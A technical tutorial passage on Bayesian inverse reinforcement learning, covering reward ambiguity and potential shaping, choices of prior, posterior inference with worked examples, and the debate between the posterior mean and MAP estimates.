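# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: priors over rewards, posterior inference and the link to maximum entropy

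## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, higher where the agent does better by its own standard. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem arises where people can perform a task but struggle to write down what makes a performance good. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples. Google Maps researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know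 of in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Usually many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning represents this ambiguity as a probability distribution over rewards. Other researchers report only the most probable reward, or choose one by maximum entropy, which favours the most random behaviour that still matches the observations. All these approaches start from the same model of decision making and are subject to the same ambiguity.

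### Markov decision processes and action values

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent acting step by step in an uncertain environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting that either names one action for each state or gives probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$.

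The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest value. The equation has exactly one solution. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to it, though slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Below, $E[h(s')]$ is the average of a function $h$ over the possible next states.

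### The inverse problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, gave the problem its modern form, which is to determine the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed the problem for MDPs, both when the whole policy is available and in the more realistic case of a finite set of observed trajectories. The observed agent is called the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"), and the recorded state-action pairs are called demonstrations. Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function can be recovered from optimal control behaviour, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.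 Economists have also long estimated preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice.

A learner can skip the reward and copy the policy directly, by training a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This may be enough if the copy only has to work in the environment where the demonstrations were collected. The reason to recover a reward is that it should remain valid when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with the point that even a small change in transition noise can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies and the learner can use it to plan again.

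Economists have the same motive. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation over time, so past purchases alone are a poor basis for predicting what buyers would do if the tax fell. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates. Such predictions depend on having recovered the right preferences.

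### Three sources of ambiguity

Suppose the reward is the same number $c$ everywhere. Then every policy has the discounted return $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Textbooks mention the special case $c = 0$. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. Their remedy was to use a linear program to find the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This produces a single answer, but the preference for sharp separation is a heuristic and provides no information about the demonstrator.

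One could simply ban constant rewards. A ban does not help with the next source of ambiguity, because it attaches to every reward, including the true one. Take any function $h$ of the state and define a new reward:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma E[h(s')] - h(s)$$

The optimal policy stays the same whatever $h$ is. To see why, subtract $h(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearrange:

$$Q^*(s,a) - h(s) = R'(s,a) + \gamma E\Big[\max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - h(s')\big)\Big]$$

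This is the Bellman equation for $R'$, with $Q^*(s,a) - h(s)$ in place of the action value. Since the solution is unique, the new action values are the old ones minus $h(s)$. This shift is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions does not change. The agent gains $\gamma h(s')$ when it enters $s'$ and loses $h(s')$ one step later, and the two cancel after discounting.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), and the operation is called potential shaping. They also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP. Klassen's slides on that paper (2016) include an example of what goes wrong without the offsetting penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a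 goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Both of these ambiguities would remain even if the demonstrator's full policy were known. Real demonstrations are finite, which adds another. They contain no actions for states the demonstrator never visited, so a candidate reward may make any action optimal there. They still provide some evidence about those states, because a competent demonstrator would have gone to any that was easy to reach and had an enormous reward. Gleave and Toyer note that differences of scale or shaping can be ignored because they never change the optimal policy, whereas many other differences do change it, perhaps only in states absent from the demonstrations. A learner that starts somewhere new may encounter those states.

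*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which introduced the Bayesian method, motivates it with an MDP of four states, $s_0$ to $s_3$, and two actions. The demonstrator always takes action $a_1$. In $s_1$ this action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each, and every other transition is deterministic. The policy keeps bringing the agent back to $s_1$. The high reward could be at $s_1$, but it could equally be at $s_2$, with $s_1$ valuable only because $s_2$ often comes next, or at $s_3$ for the same reason. These rewards are three different accounts of what the agent wants, rather than shaped copies of one another or degenerate constants, and each reasonably explains the same behaviour.

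Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in the intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose this test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ambiguity from shaping passes this test when the use is to compute an optimal policy in the original environment, but prediction in a changed environment is more demanding.

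### What a fully known policy leaves open

A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals which action is best in a state but not by how much. A demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more, provided that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The usual model is the Boltzmann policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where the rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours higher-valued actions. Under this model the relative frequency of two actions measures the gap between their values:

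$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta\,\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big)$$

The policy depends only on the differences between action values in each state. Adding 100 to the value of every action in a state leaves the policy there unchanged, so even unlimited data determine that state's action values only up to an unknown constant. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, Cao and colleagues count $nk$ numbers in the reward but only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers in the policy, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves $n$ numbers in the reward undetermined.

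The free numbers are the values of the states. Any function $v(s)$ can serve as the value of the best action in $s$. The observed frequencies then give the value of every other action, and the Bellman equation gives a reward, $R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma E[v(s')]$, that reproduces the policy exactly. Changing $v$ is potential shaping again. Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that both models of the demonstrator allow the same set of rewards. All this assumes that $\beta$ is known. If it isn't, the scale of the reward can't be determined either, because doubling the reward while halving $\beta$ gives the same policy.

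Shaping never changes the optimal policy, but it still matters because the shaping term contains an average over next states under one particular transition law. Suppose an agent is at a junction, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Turning left gives a reward of 1 and leads to town B, while turning right gives no reward and leads to town C. The agent then stays in that town and receives no further reward. If we shape this reward with $h = 10$ at town C and zero elsewhere, turning right gives a reward of 9 and every step spent in C gives −1. Discounted to the moment of turning, the penalties in C total −9 and cancel the reward for turning right. Turning left is still better by exactly 1, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish the two rewards.

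Then roadworks divert the right-hand road to B. Left is still better under the true reward, but under the shaped reward the agent turns right, collects 9 and avoids the penalty, which applies only in C. If the learner had attached the 9 to arriving in C instead of to turning right, the agent would no longer receive it after the diversion. But in the original environment turning right always led to C, so the learner could not tell from the data which of the two carried the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a separate ambiguity, which they call S'-redistribution, where reward is moved among the possible next states of an action while its average stays the same.

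### Watching the same agent in two environments

We can reduce this ambiguity by also watching the demonstrator after the roadworks. If it still prefers left, we can rule out the shaped reward.

Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose two agents share a reward but act under different transition laws $T$ and $\tilde T$, or with different discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, and both policies are fully known. Each policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown state values. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. The reward is then determined up to an added constant, or else no reward fits both policies, provided the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". The condition concerns functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfying

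$$w(s) - \gamma E_{T}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma E_{\tilde T}[\tilde w(s')]$$

for all states and actions, and it requires that at least one of the two be constant. Less formally, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it, identification fails when a non-trivial shaping is consistent with both environments. The theorem concerns agents with the randomness bonus, but the same equations arise for a Boltzmann policy with known $\beta$. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later gave a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient, and extended it to three environments.

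This is a strong result, but it requires exact policies and correct discount factors. In practice, policies have to be estimated from samples, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward if the linear system is poorly conditioned, as it would be for two nearly identical environments. In a toy domain with two demonstrators, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that every assumed pair of discount factors led to a unique reward reproducing both policies, but about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks, so a unique reward can still be wrong.

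When the learner can choose the environments, its choices substantially affect how much data it needs. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first cycles through the available transition laws to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always requests a demonstration under the law that would add the most information. In their experiments, this produced an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. The method cannot recover what no available environment reveals, such as the reward at a state that is unreachable in all of them.

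A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out most shaping because the added term generally varies with the action. Cao and colleagues show that under this restriction a single environment can be enough to identify the reward, if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. But if the demonstrator also cares about which actions it takes, no reward of this form may fit its behaviour.

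### Bayes' rule

Since in most applications several rewards will survive the data, it helps to be able to say how plausible each of them is. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such judgements in the light of evidence. It starts from a prior, $P(R)$, the probability given to each candidate reward before seeing any demonstrations. The likelihood, $P(D \mid R)$, is the probability that the demonstrator would have produced the demonstrations $D$ if $R$ were its reward. In Bayesian IRL it usually comes from the Boltzmann policy. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the data:

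$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose three candidate rewards have prior probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the recorded actions have probability 0.06 under each of the first two and 0.02 under the third. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, and dividing these by their sum, 0.05, gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The third reward has become less probable, but the odds between the first two are still two to one. If those two rewards produce the same policy, as a reward and its shaped copy do, more demonstrations from that environment will never change these odds, because only the prior distinguishes the two rewards.

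## The case for keeping a full distribution over rewards

When several rewards fit the data, one option is to report each with its probability. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this in 2007, when researchers treated inverse reinforcement learning as a search for the one reward that explains an agent's behaviour.

Sometimes the reward is interesting in itself, for example in a model of how an animal learns, or in a poker program that exploits an opponent's preference for certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is only a means of finding a policy that does well by the demonstrator's standard.

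### Actions as evidence

In the 2007 model, a reward is a vector of $N$ numbers between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, one for each state. The reward does not depend on the action, because demonstrations usually contain little information about what individual actions are worth and a more flexible reward could overfit.

Two assumptions turn actions into evidence. The demonstrator tries to collect as much reward as it can, so it never acts merely to explore, and its policy stays the same whatever it has done or seen before. Given the reward, each recorded choice is then independent of the others, and the likelihood is a product of Boltzmann terms, one per state-action pair. Multiplying by the prior gives

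$$P(R \mid D) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\Big)\, P(R)$$

where $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the action value under the reward $R$. This form treats the normaliser of the likelihood as a constant, although it depends on $R$.

Ng and Russell's linear program requires the complete optimal policy, while the Bayesian model needs only some state-action pairs, which may include mistakes. If a second agent has the same reward, its demonstrations add more factors to the likelihood.

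### What each prior assumes

When they have no further information about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The shape of that distribution reflects a prior belief about the task.

The uniform prior on the range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$ suits a learner with no information about the rewards beyond their range. If the range is also left unspecified, Ramachandran and Amir suggest an improper prior, which gives every real vector the same density, so its integral is infinite.

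In many tasks, only a few states have significant rewards. For these tasks, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) suggests a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero, with densities proportional to $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$ and $\exp(-|r|/2\sigma)$. Both make large rewards improbable, but the Gaussian penalises the sum of squared rewards, while the Laplacian penalises the sum of absolute values. A reward of 4 in one state therefore has a larger Gaussian penalty than a reward of 1 in each of four states, because the sums of squares are 16 and 4. The Laplacian penalty is the same for both, since the absolute values sum to 4 in each case. The Laplacian is therefore the better match for the belief that most states are worth nothing and a few are worth a lot.

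In a planning problem with a goal, we expect low rewards nearly everywhere and a high reward at the goal. For such problems, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta prior with density proportional to $1/\sqrt{r(R_{\max}-r)}$, which peaks at both ends of the range from 0 to $R_{\max}$. But this prior is symmetric, so a draw from it gives about half of the states a high reward. An asymmetric Beta prior, such as Beta(0.1, 0.9), whose mean is a tenth of the range, would fit the expectation better. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), interpret the Beta prior differently, treating the number assigned to a state as the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as receiving a fixed payment there.

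All these priors treat states separately, which wastes information when similar states have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's example is an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, looking for treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state lists the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in a single fact often have similar rewards. Once the agent picks up the treasure, for instance, the lock on the door no longer matters. They express this with an Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets:

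$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. With this sign convention, a negative $J$ makes neighbours likely to have similar rewards, and a positive $J$ makes their rewards likely to differ. $H$ shifts the prior towards lower or higher rewards in all states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) instead uses a Gaussian prior whose covariance matrix can correlate the rewards of any two states. If the demonstrator's whole optimal policy is available, the posterior is this Gaussian restricted to rewards under which no other action is better.

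Researchers do not always use this freedom to choose a prior. For example, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions several of the 2007 priors but uses the uniform one and leaves the effect of the others to future work.

### A worked example: five choices at a fork

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left (L) gives reward $x$, going right (R) gives reward $y$, and the episode then ends, so each action's value is its reward. Let $\beta = 1$, and give $x$ and $y$ independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent reaches the fork five times, going left four times and right once.

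Only the difference $d = x - y$ affects its choices. The Boltzmann policy goes left with probability

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + e^y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

and the likelihood of the five choices is $\sigma(d)^4\,\sigma(-d)$. Without a prior, the best-fitting $d$ makes the predicted frequency equal to the observed one. Setting $\sigma(d) = 0.8$ gives the maximum-likelihood value $d = \log 4 \approx 1.39$.

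Under the prior, $d$ has mean 0 and variance 2. The logarithm of the posterior density is therefore, up to a constant,

$$4\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d) - \frac{d^2}{4}$$

Its derivative is zero where $4 - 5\sigma(d) = d/2$, so the MAP estimate, the point of highest posterior density, is about 0.90. The prior has pulled the estimate towards zero. The posterior mean, computed by numerical integration, is about 0.99. It is higher than the MAP estimate because the posterior has a longer right tail.

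The posterior also shows that five choices leave much uncertainty about the rewards. Its standard deviation is about 0.85, down from 1.41 under the prior, and it gives a probability of about 12% that going right has the higher reward.

The posterior distribution of $x + y$ is the same as its prior, because the likelihood does not contain $x + y$ and the equal prior variances of $x$ and $y$ make the sum independent of $d$. This limits how much the agent's choices can reveal about $x$. Five choices reduce the standard deviation of $x$ from 1 to about 0.82. An unlimited number would determine $d$ exactly but leave $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.71.

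The improper uniform prior fails here because the likelihood stays constant as $x$ and $y$ rise together. The posterior therefore integrates to infinity, as the prior does, and cannot be normalised into a probability distribution. The same happens in any discounted MDP with a correctly normalised Boltzmann likelihood, since adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy.

If the agent goes left all five times, the likelihood $\sigma(d)^5$ keeps rising as $d$ grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate diverges to infinity. With the prior, the MAP condition becomes $5(1-\sigma(d)) = d/2$, which gives about 1.63, and the posterior mean is about 1.78. These values are sensible, but they depend heavily on the prior, because unanimous choices show which path the agent prefers and put hardly any upper limit on how strong that preference is. If $x$ and $y$ had prior standard deviations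 of 10 instead of 1, the MAP estimate would be about 5.2.

### Acting on the average reward

A learner with a posterior over rewards still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it can average the rewards under the posterior and plan for that average.

Fix a policy $\pi$ and write $V^\pi$ for the vector of its values, meaning the expected discounted reward from each starting state. If $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, then $V^\pi = R + \gamma T^\pi V^\pi$. Solving for the values gives

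$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R$$

The matrix depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Its row for state $s$, which we can call $w(s,\pi)$, contains the expected discounted number of visits to each state starting from $s$. Averaging over the posterior, with $\bar R$ for the posterior mean reward, gives

$$E\big[V^\pi(s;R)\big] = E\big[w(s,\pi)\cdot R\big] = w(s,\pi)\cdot \bar R = V^\pi(s;\bar R)$$

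The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP with reward $\bar R$. The optimal policy for that MDP maximises this value in every state, so it also maximises the expected return under the posterior. The proof does not require the transition law to be the one the demonstrator faced, so if the posterior is sound, the same average reward can also be used in a changed environment.

Planning for the posterior mean reward can select a different policy from planning for the most probable reward. Suppose three rewards have posterior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the learner can choose between two policies. The first policy returns 1 under the most probable reward and 0 under the others. The second returns 3 under the second reward and 0 under the others. Planning for the most probable reward selects the first policy, which has an expected return of 0.6 over the posterior, while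 planning for the mean selects the second, which has an expected return of 0.9.

Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss for every $p$, where the loss is the $p$-norm of the vector of value lost in each state. Their argument works for $p = 1$, where the norm is a plain sum, but the conclusion can fail for $p = 2$. Take two equally probable rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and two separate decisions. In the first, action $a$ loses 1 if $R_1$ is true and action $b$ loses 1.1 if $R_2$ is true. In the second, action $c$ loses 1.1 if $R_1$ is true and action $d$ loses 1 if $R_2$ is true. The optimal policy for the mean reward chooses $a$ and $d$, which gives a 2-norm loss of 1 under either reward. Choosing $a$ and $c$ loses nothing under $R_2$ and $\sqrt{1 + 1.21} \approx 1.49$ under $R_1$, an average of about 0.74.

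If the goal is to recover the reward itself, the right summary of the posterior depends on the loss function. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. Ramachandran and Amir consider the MAP estimate less representative than either, because posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks.

The theorem is also an argument against keeping the distribution, because a learner that maximizes only expected return can plan with the average reward alone. However, the learner needs the distribution to compute that average and to update it when new demonstrations arrive, since two posteriors with the same mean can change differently in response to the same evidence. Avoiding very bad outcomes also requires knowing more than the mean.

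### The 2007 experiments and a contrary result

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the true rewards from independent Gaussians. They trained one kind of demonstrator with Q-learning but kept it slightly short of the optimal policy. The other kind maximised its reward over only the next $k$ steps, with $k$ slightly below the horizon. Neither follows the Boltzmann policy, so the assumed likelihood was only roughly right. The prior was also wrong, because the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm used a uniform one.

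They drew posterior samples with the PolicyWalk algorithm and compared the results with those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The Bayesian method's estimates were substantially closer to the true reward, and its policies lost less value. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of baseline, because Ng and Russell's algorithm is designed for an optimal policy and neither demonstrator had one.

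For a 16-state problem, they also checked the posterior itself by collecting the generated rewards that had led the demonstrator to the same trajectory and plotting them beside the posterior samples for two of the states. The two sets of points looked alike, which is encouraging, but the comparison left out the other 14 states. In the adventure games, which they built by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base, the Ising prior produced significantly smaller reward errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors. This is their most direct evidence that putting knowledge about the task into the prior improves the reward estimates.

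Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, got much weaker results from the same model. They tested it on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging over 100 runs and using a standard sampler in place of PolicyWalk. The results depended heavily on the sampler's starting point. Ng and Russell's solution was the best starting point, but even then the model improved on it only slightly. On average, the model's policies were no better than the demonstrator's, and in many cases they were significantly worse. They attributed this to a "very restrictive prior".

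### Uncertainty about the demonstrator

Their alternative puts a prior on the policy as well as on the reward. The model draws a reward, then draws a policy from a distribution that depends on that reward. The likelihood of a reward is the probability of the demonstrations averaged over the policies an agent with that reward might follow. The experiments used Boltzmann policies with a Gamma(1,1) prior on the unknown $\beta$.

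In the same tests, this model produced policies that clearly beat the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. This is possible because a Boltzmann demonstrator makes random mistakes, which the learner need not repeat once it has inferred the reward.

It is less clear that the reward prior explains the improvement, since Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave each state's reward a Beta(1,1) prior, which is uniform from 0 to 1. The improvement more likely comes from allowing for uncertainty about $\beta$ and from properly normalised choice probabilities, which replace the exponential term that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the 2007 approach.

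When $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the reward is again ambiguous. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, resolve this with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states are non-negative and sum to one. This fixes the scale, so $\beta$ can be interpreted separately from it.

They also propose a model without the Boltzmann policy, which they find awkward and hard to justify. The learner first infers a distribution over policies directly from the recorded actions. For each policy sampled from this distribution and each candidate reward, it computes the most value the policy loses in any state compared with an optimal policy. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal for a reward if this loss is below $\varepsilon$. The learner puts a prior on $\varepsilon$, such as an exponential that favours small values, and for each $\varepsilon$ it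 considers only the rewards for which the policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal. This requires an assumption about how good the demonstrator is, but no formula for how it makes mistakes. On a small chain-shaped test problem with long demonstrations, the method needed far fewer samples than simple Monte Carlo sampling in the Boltzmann model.

### Demonstrators who want different things

Data often come from several people with different aims, and a single reward fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf handle this with a hierarchical prior, in which each demonstrator has its own reward drawn from a common distribution. The learner infers that distribution along with the rewards. In random MDPs, the method's advantage over a model with one shared reward grew with the number of demonstrators, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse. But as the survey *Bayesian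 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, the method has no further mechanism for grouping demonstrations that probably share a reward.

Choi and Kim grouped trajectories by reward without fixing the number of groups in advance. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each new trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. Suppose ten trajectories form groups of six and four, and $\alpha = 1$. Before using the eleventh trajectory's actions, the learner gives it probability 6/11 of joining the larger group, 4/11 of joining the smaller and 1/11 of starting its own. The learner then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of those actions under the group's reward, and draws the reward of a new group from the prior over rewards.

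In a driving simulation with three driving styles, this method found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average. Its loss in value was about 0.35, compared with 0.52 for inferring a reward from each trajectory separately. The uniform and Gaussian reward priors gave almost the same results. The method also sorted twelve recordings of four *Mario Bros.* players into five groups by style. It placed one recording of a coin collector with those of the expert player and split the recordings of a player who liked killing enemies.

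In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) reimplemented this approach on a 100-cell grid containing coloured objects. Given ten trajectories from an agent that liked red objects and ten from one that liked blue objects, their sampler found two groups and assigned every trajectory correctly. Their maximum entropy baseline fits a single reward, so its grouping score is necessarily zero.

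With a third type of agent, the grouping was much worse. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0 for random grouping, fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. Katupilla and Lakshminath report that the sampler identified three types, though only briefly on one grid. They attribute the errors to overlapping behaviour. One grid contained no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only show that it avoided red, and no prior can separate types that behave the same way.

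Finding the correct groups also does not guarantee finding the correct rewards. For the two-type problem, the paper reports an average distance of 1.355 between the true and recovered weights, after scaling all weight vectors to length one. Perpendicular vectors of length one are 1.41 apart, so this figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the relevant weights as accurately recovered.

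### Rewards that depend on history

A robot that delivers coffee should get a reward for entering the office only if it has already picked up a cup. A reward that depends only on the robot's current location cannot express this condition. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) therefore infer reward machines in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. A reward machine has a few internal states that serve as memory. It reads a label for each place the agent visits, and each label can change the machine's state and produce a reward. Combining the machine's state with the agent's location gives an ordinary MDP, so the learner can compute action values and a Boltzmann likelihood as before.

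Topper and colleagues started with a uniform prior over machines and found that favoring simple ones helped. They gave each transition a 3/4 probability of producing no reward and a 3/5 probability of leaving the machine in the same state. On three small gridworlds, the learned policies earned 1.0, 0.68 and 2.0 per episode, while the noisy demonstrators earned 1.0, 0.55 and 1.37. These results benefited from giving the algorithm the number of internal states and the possible reward values, and from keeping the best-scoring of three runs.

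Here they searched for the most probable reward machine instead of keeping the full distribution, because it was unclear to them what averaging two machines would mean. In principle, one can run all the sampled machines side by side on the same labels and average the rewards they produce, and the theorem about the mean reward then applies again. But the memory of the combined machine grows exponentially with the number of sampled machines. Ten machines with three internal states each can need up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combined states, which is a practical reason to search for a single machine.

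### The present case against a single estimate

IRL is now used in robotics, in Google Maps and in cars in heavy traffic, but these systems generally learn only a point estimate of the reward. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) object that a point estimate leaves out both the ambiguity that would remain with unlimited demonstrations and the uncertainty that comes from having only a few. A posterior represents both, so the learner can choose a policy that performs reasonably well across the plausible rewards, or ask for demonstrations where the remaining uncertainty matters most.

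Their gridworld experiment shows how large this uncertainty can be. Each of 100 random worlds had 64 states, and the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps, which covered at most 25 states. They scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy under the true reward gets 100. The policy for the posterior mean, computed from high-quality posterior samples, scored 75.4 under the true reward. Its average score over the whole posterior was 112.1, whereas the policy that was optimal for the true reward averaged only 64.0. That policy does not specifically avoid states missing from the demonstrations, some of which could be harmful as far as the learner can tell.

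This comparison did not include a learner that plans for a single most probable reward, so it does not measure how much a point estimate would have hurt performance. The Atari experiments, which used 20 demonstrations per game, did include a strong method that learns a point estimate. It scored 20.0 in Pong and 740 in Space Invaders, while the Bayesian method scored 19.7 and 701, differences within the margin of error. In both games the learner was tested in the same environment in which the demonstrator had played, where ambiguity about the reward does the least harm.

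## The case for the single most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner should report the MAP estimate, the reward at which the posterior is highest, rather than the posterior mean. They keep the 2007 prior and the Boltzmann likelihood, now with its normaliser, and object only to the averaging. The mean averages over every possible reward, including infinitely many under which the demonstrator's actions would have been mistakes, so planning for it can produce a policy that contradicts the demonstrations. The MAP estimate involves no averaging, so the many implausible rewards elsewhere in the posterior cannot shift it.

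### The reward optimality region

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy $\pi$. Choi and Kim call the set of rewards that make $\pi$ optimal the reward optimality region. It contains every reward that satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a;R) \le V^\pi(s;R) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a;R)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. In other words, no departure from $\pi$ pays. Ng and Russell had already derived this condition.

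For a fixed policy, both sides of each inequality are linear in the reward. Each inequality therefore divides the space of rewards along a flat boundary, and the region contains the rewards that satisfy every inequality. Constant rewards always do, so the region does not remove the ambiguity. The region is also convex, meaning that any weighted average of rewards in it is also in it.

### A chain of five states

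Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row, $s_1$ to $s_5$, and a discount factor of 0.9. Action $a_1$ moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while $a_2$ always takes it to $s_1$. The true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the optimal policy takes $a_1$ in every state to reach the large reward at $s_5$. The learner sees the optimal action in every state, knows that the three middle rewards are zero, and has to infer $x = R(s_1)$ and $y = R(s_5)$, both between 0 and 1.

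If a move past either end leaves the agent where it is, we can work out the region by hand. Solving the linear equations for the policy that always takes $a_1$ gives

$$V(s_1) \approx 2.74x + 1.87y, \qquad V(s_2) \approx 1.40x + 2.22y$$

In $s_1$, action $a_2$ keeps the agent in place, while $a_1$ gives it a 60% chance of reaching $s_2$. So $a_1$ is better when $V(s_2) \ge V(s_1)$, which means $x \le 0.26y$. The other states impose weaker conditions, such as $x \le 0.50y$ in $s_2$. The region is therefore a thin triangle covering about 13% of the unit square, and the true reward lies inside it.

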